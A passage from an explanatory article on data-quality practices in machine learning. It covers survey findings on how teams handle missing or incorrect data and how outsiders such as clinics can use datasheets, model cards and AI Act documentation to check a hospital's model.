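| Trouble with missing critical values | 43% |
| Trouble with lack of documentation | 41% |
| Trouble with incorrect values | 33% |

The most common practice can add errors if nobody knows why the values are missing. Respondents noted that thorough checking takes a lot of resources, and only half reported verifying accuracy. The most common reason for dealing with data problems, chosen by 68%, was their effect on the model's performance. But measuring performance won't expose faults that the test set shares with the training data.

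People who worked with legal teams were familiar with an average of 3.8 aspects of data protection, compared with 1.9 for those who didn't. This may be partly because large or heavily regulated organisations have both more legal staff and better-informed engineers. Teams that took steps to represent groups fairly were also more likely to report biased data. Wang and colleagues are sensible not to conclude that the steps failed, since teams probably take them after noticing a problem.

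The percentages are less certain than their intervals suggest. The 50% figure has a 95% interval of 43% to 57%, but that interval accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, and this sample wasn't random. The researchers sent the survey to contacts at more than 50 organisations, asked them to pass it on, and posted it in online groups. Nearly 30% of respondents worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees. The researchers also relied on what respondents said they did, without checking their data.

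### What an outsider can verify

A clinic considering the hospital's model will see documents before it sees any patients' results. Yalta and Yalta describe two common formats. A datasheet records where a data set came from, what it contains, how people collected it and what it is for. A model card summarises a model's behaviour, training data, test conditions and results for different groups. The AI Act adds technical documentation for the authorities and instructions for users.

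| Document | What a reader can check | What needs more access |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Whether the source, dates and patients suit the new use | Whether the labels are true, which requires the patients or another hospital's records |
| Model card | Whether the test covered similar patients and enough of them | Whether the scores hold, which requires the model and local reference labels |
| Instructions for use | Whether the declared accuracy meets the buyer's own limit | How the provider obtained the figure |
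| Technical documentation | Little, because companies don't have to publish it | An authority can demand it and compare it with the system |

A datasheet is more useful than a model card for finding patterned label errors, because it can show that the script that assigned the labels searched only one hospital's admissions. If the test labels came from the same script, a model card could report excellent results for every group without revealing the problem. But outsiders can test a model card's performance claims, as the University of Michigan did with Epic's sepsis model.

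Yalta and Yalta propose another format, which would show how much each category of data contributed to training. This would help a regulator see that a model relied heavily on, say, billing records, but not whether those records were correct.

Whichever format the hospital chooses, it should give counts as well as percentages and explain how staff confirmed each outcome. If it reports "three returns among 300 cleared patients, confirmed by phone, all three among the 40 who live across the river" rather than just "1% error", the clinic can recalculate the limits and see which of its own patients it should test first.
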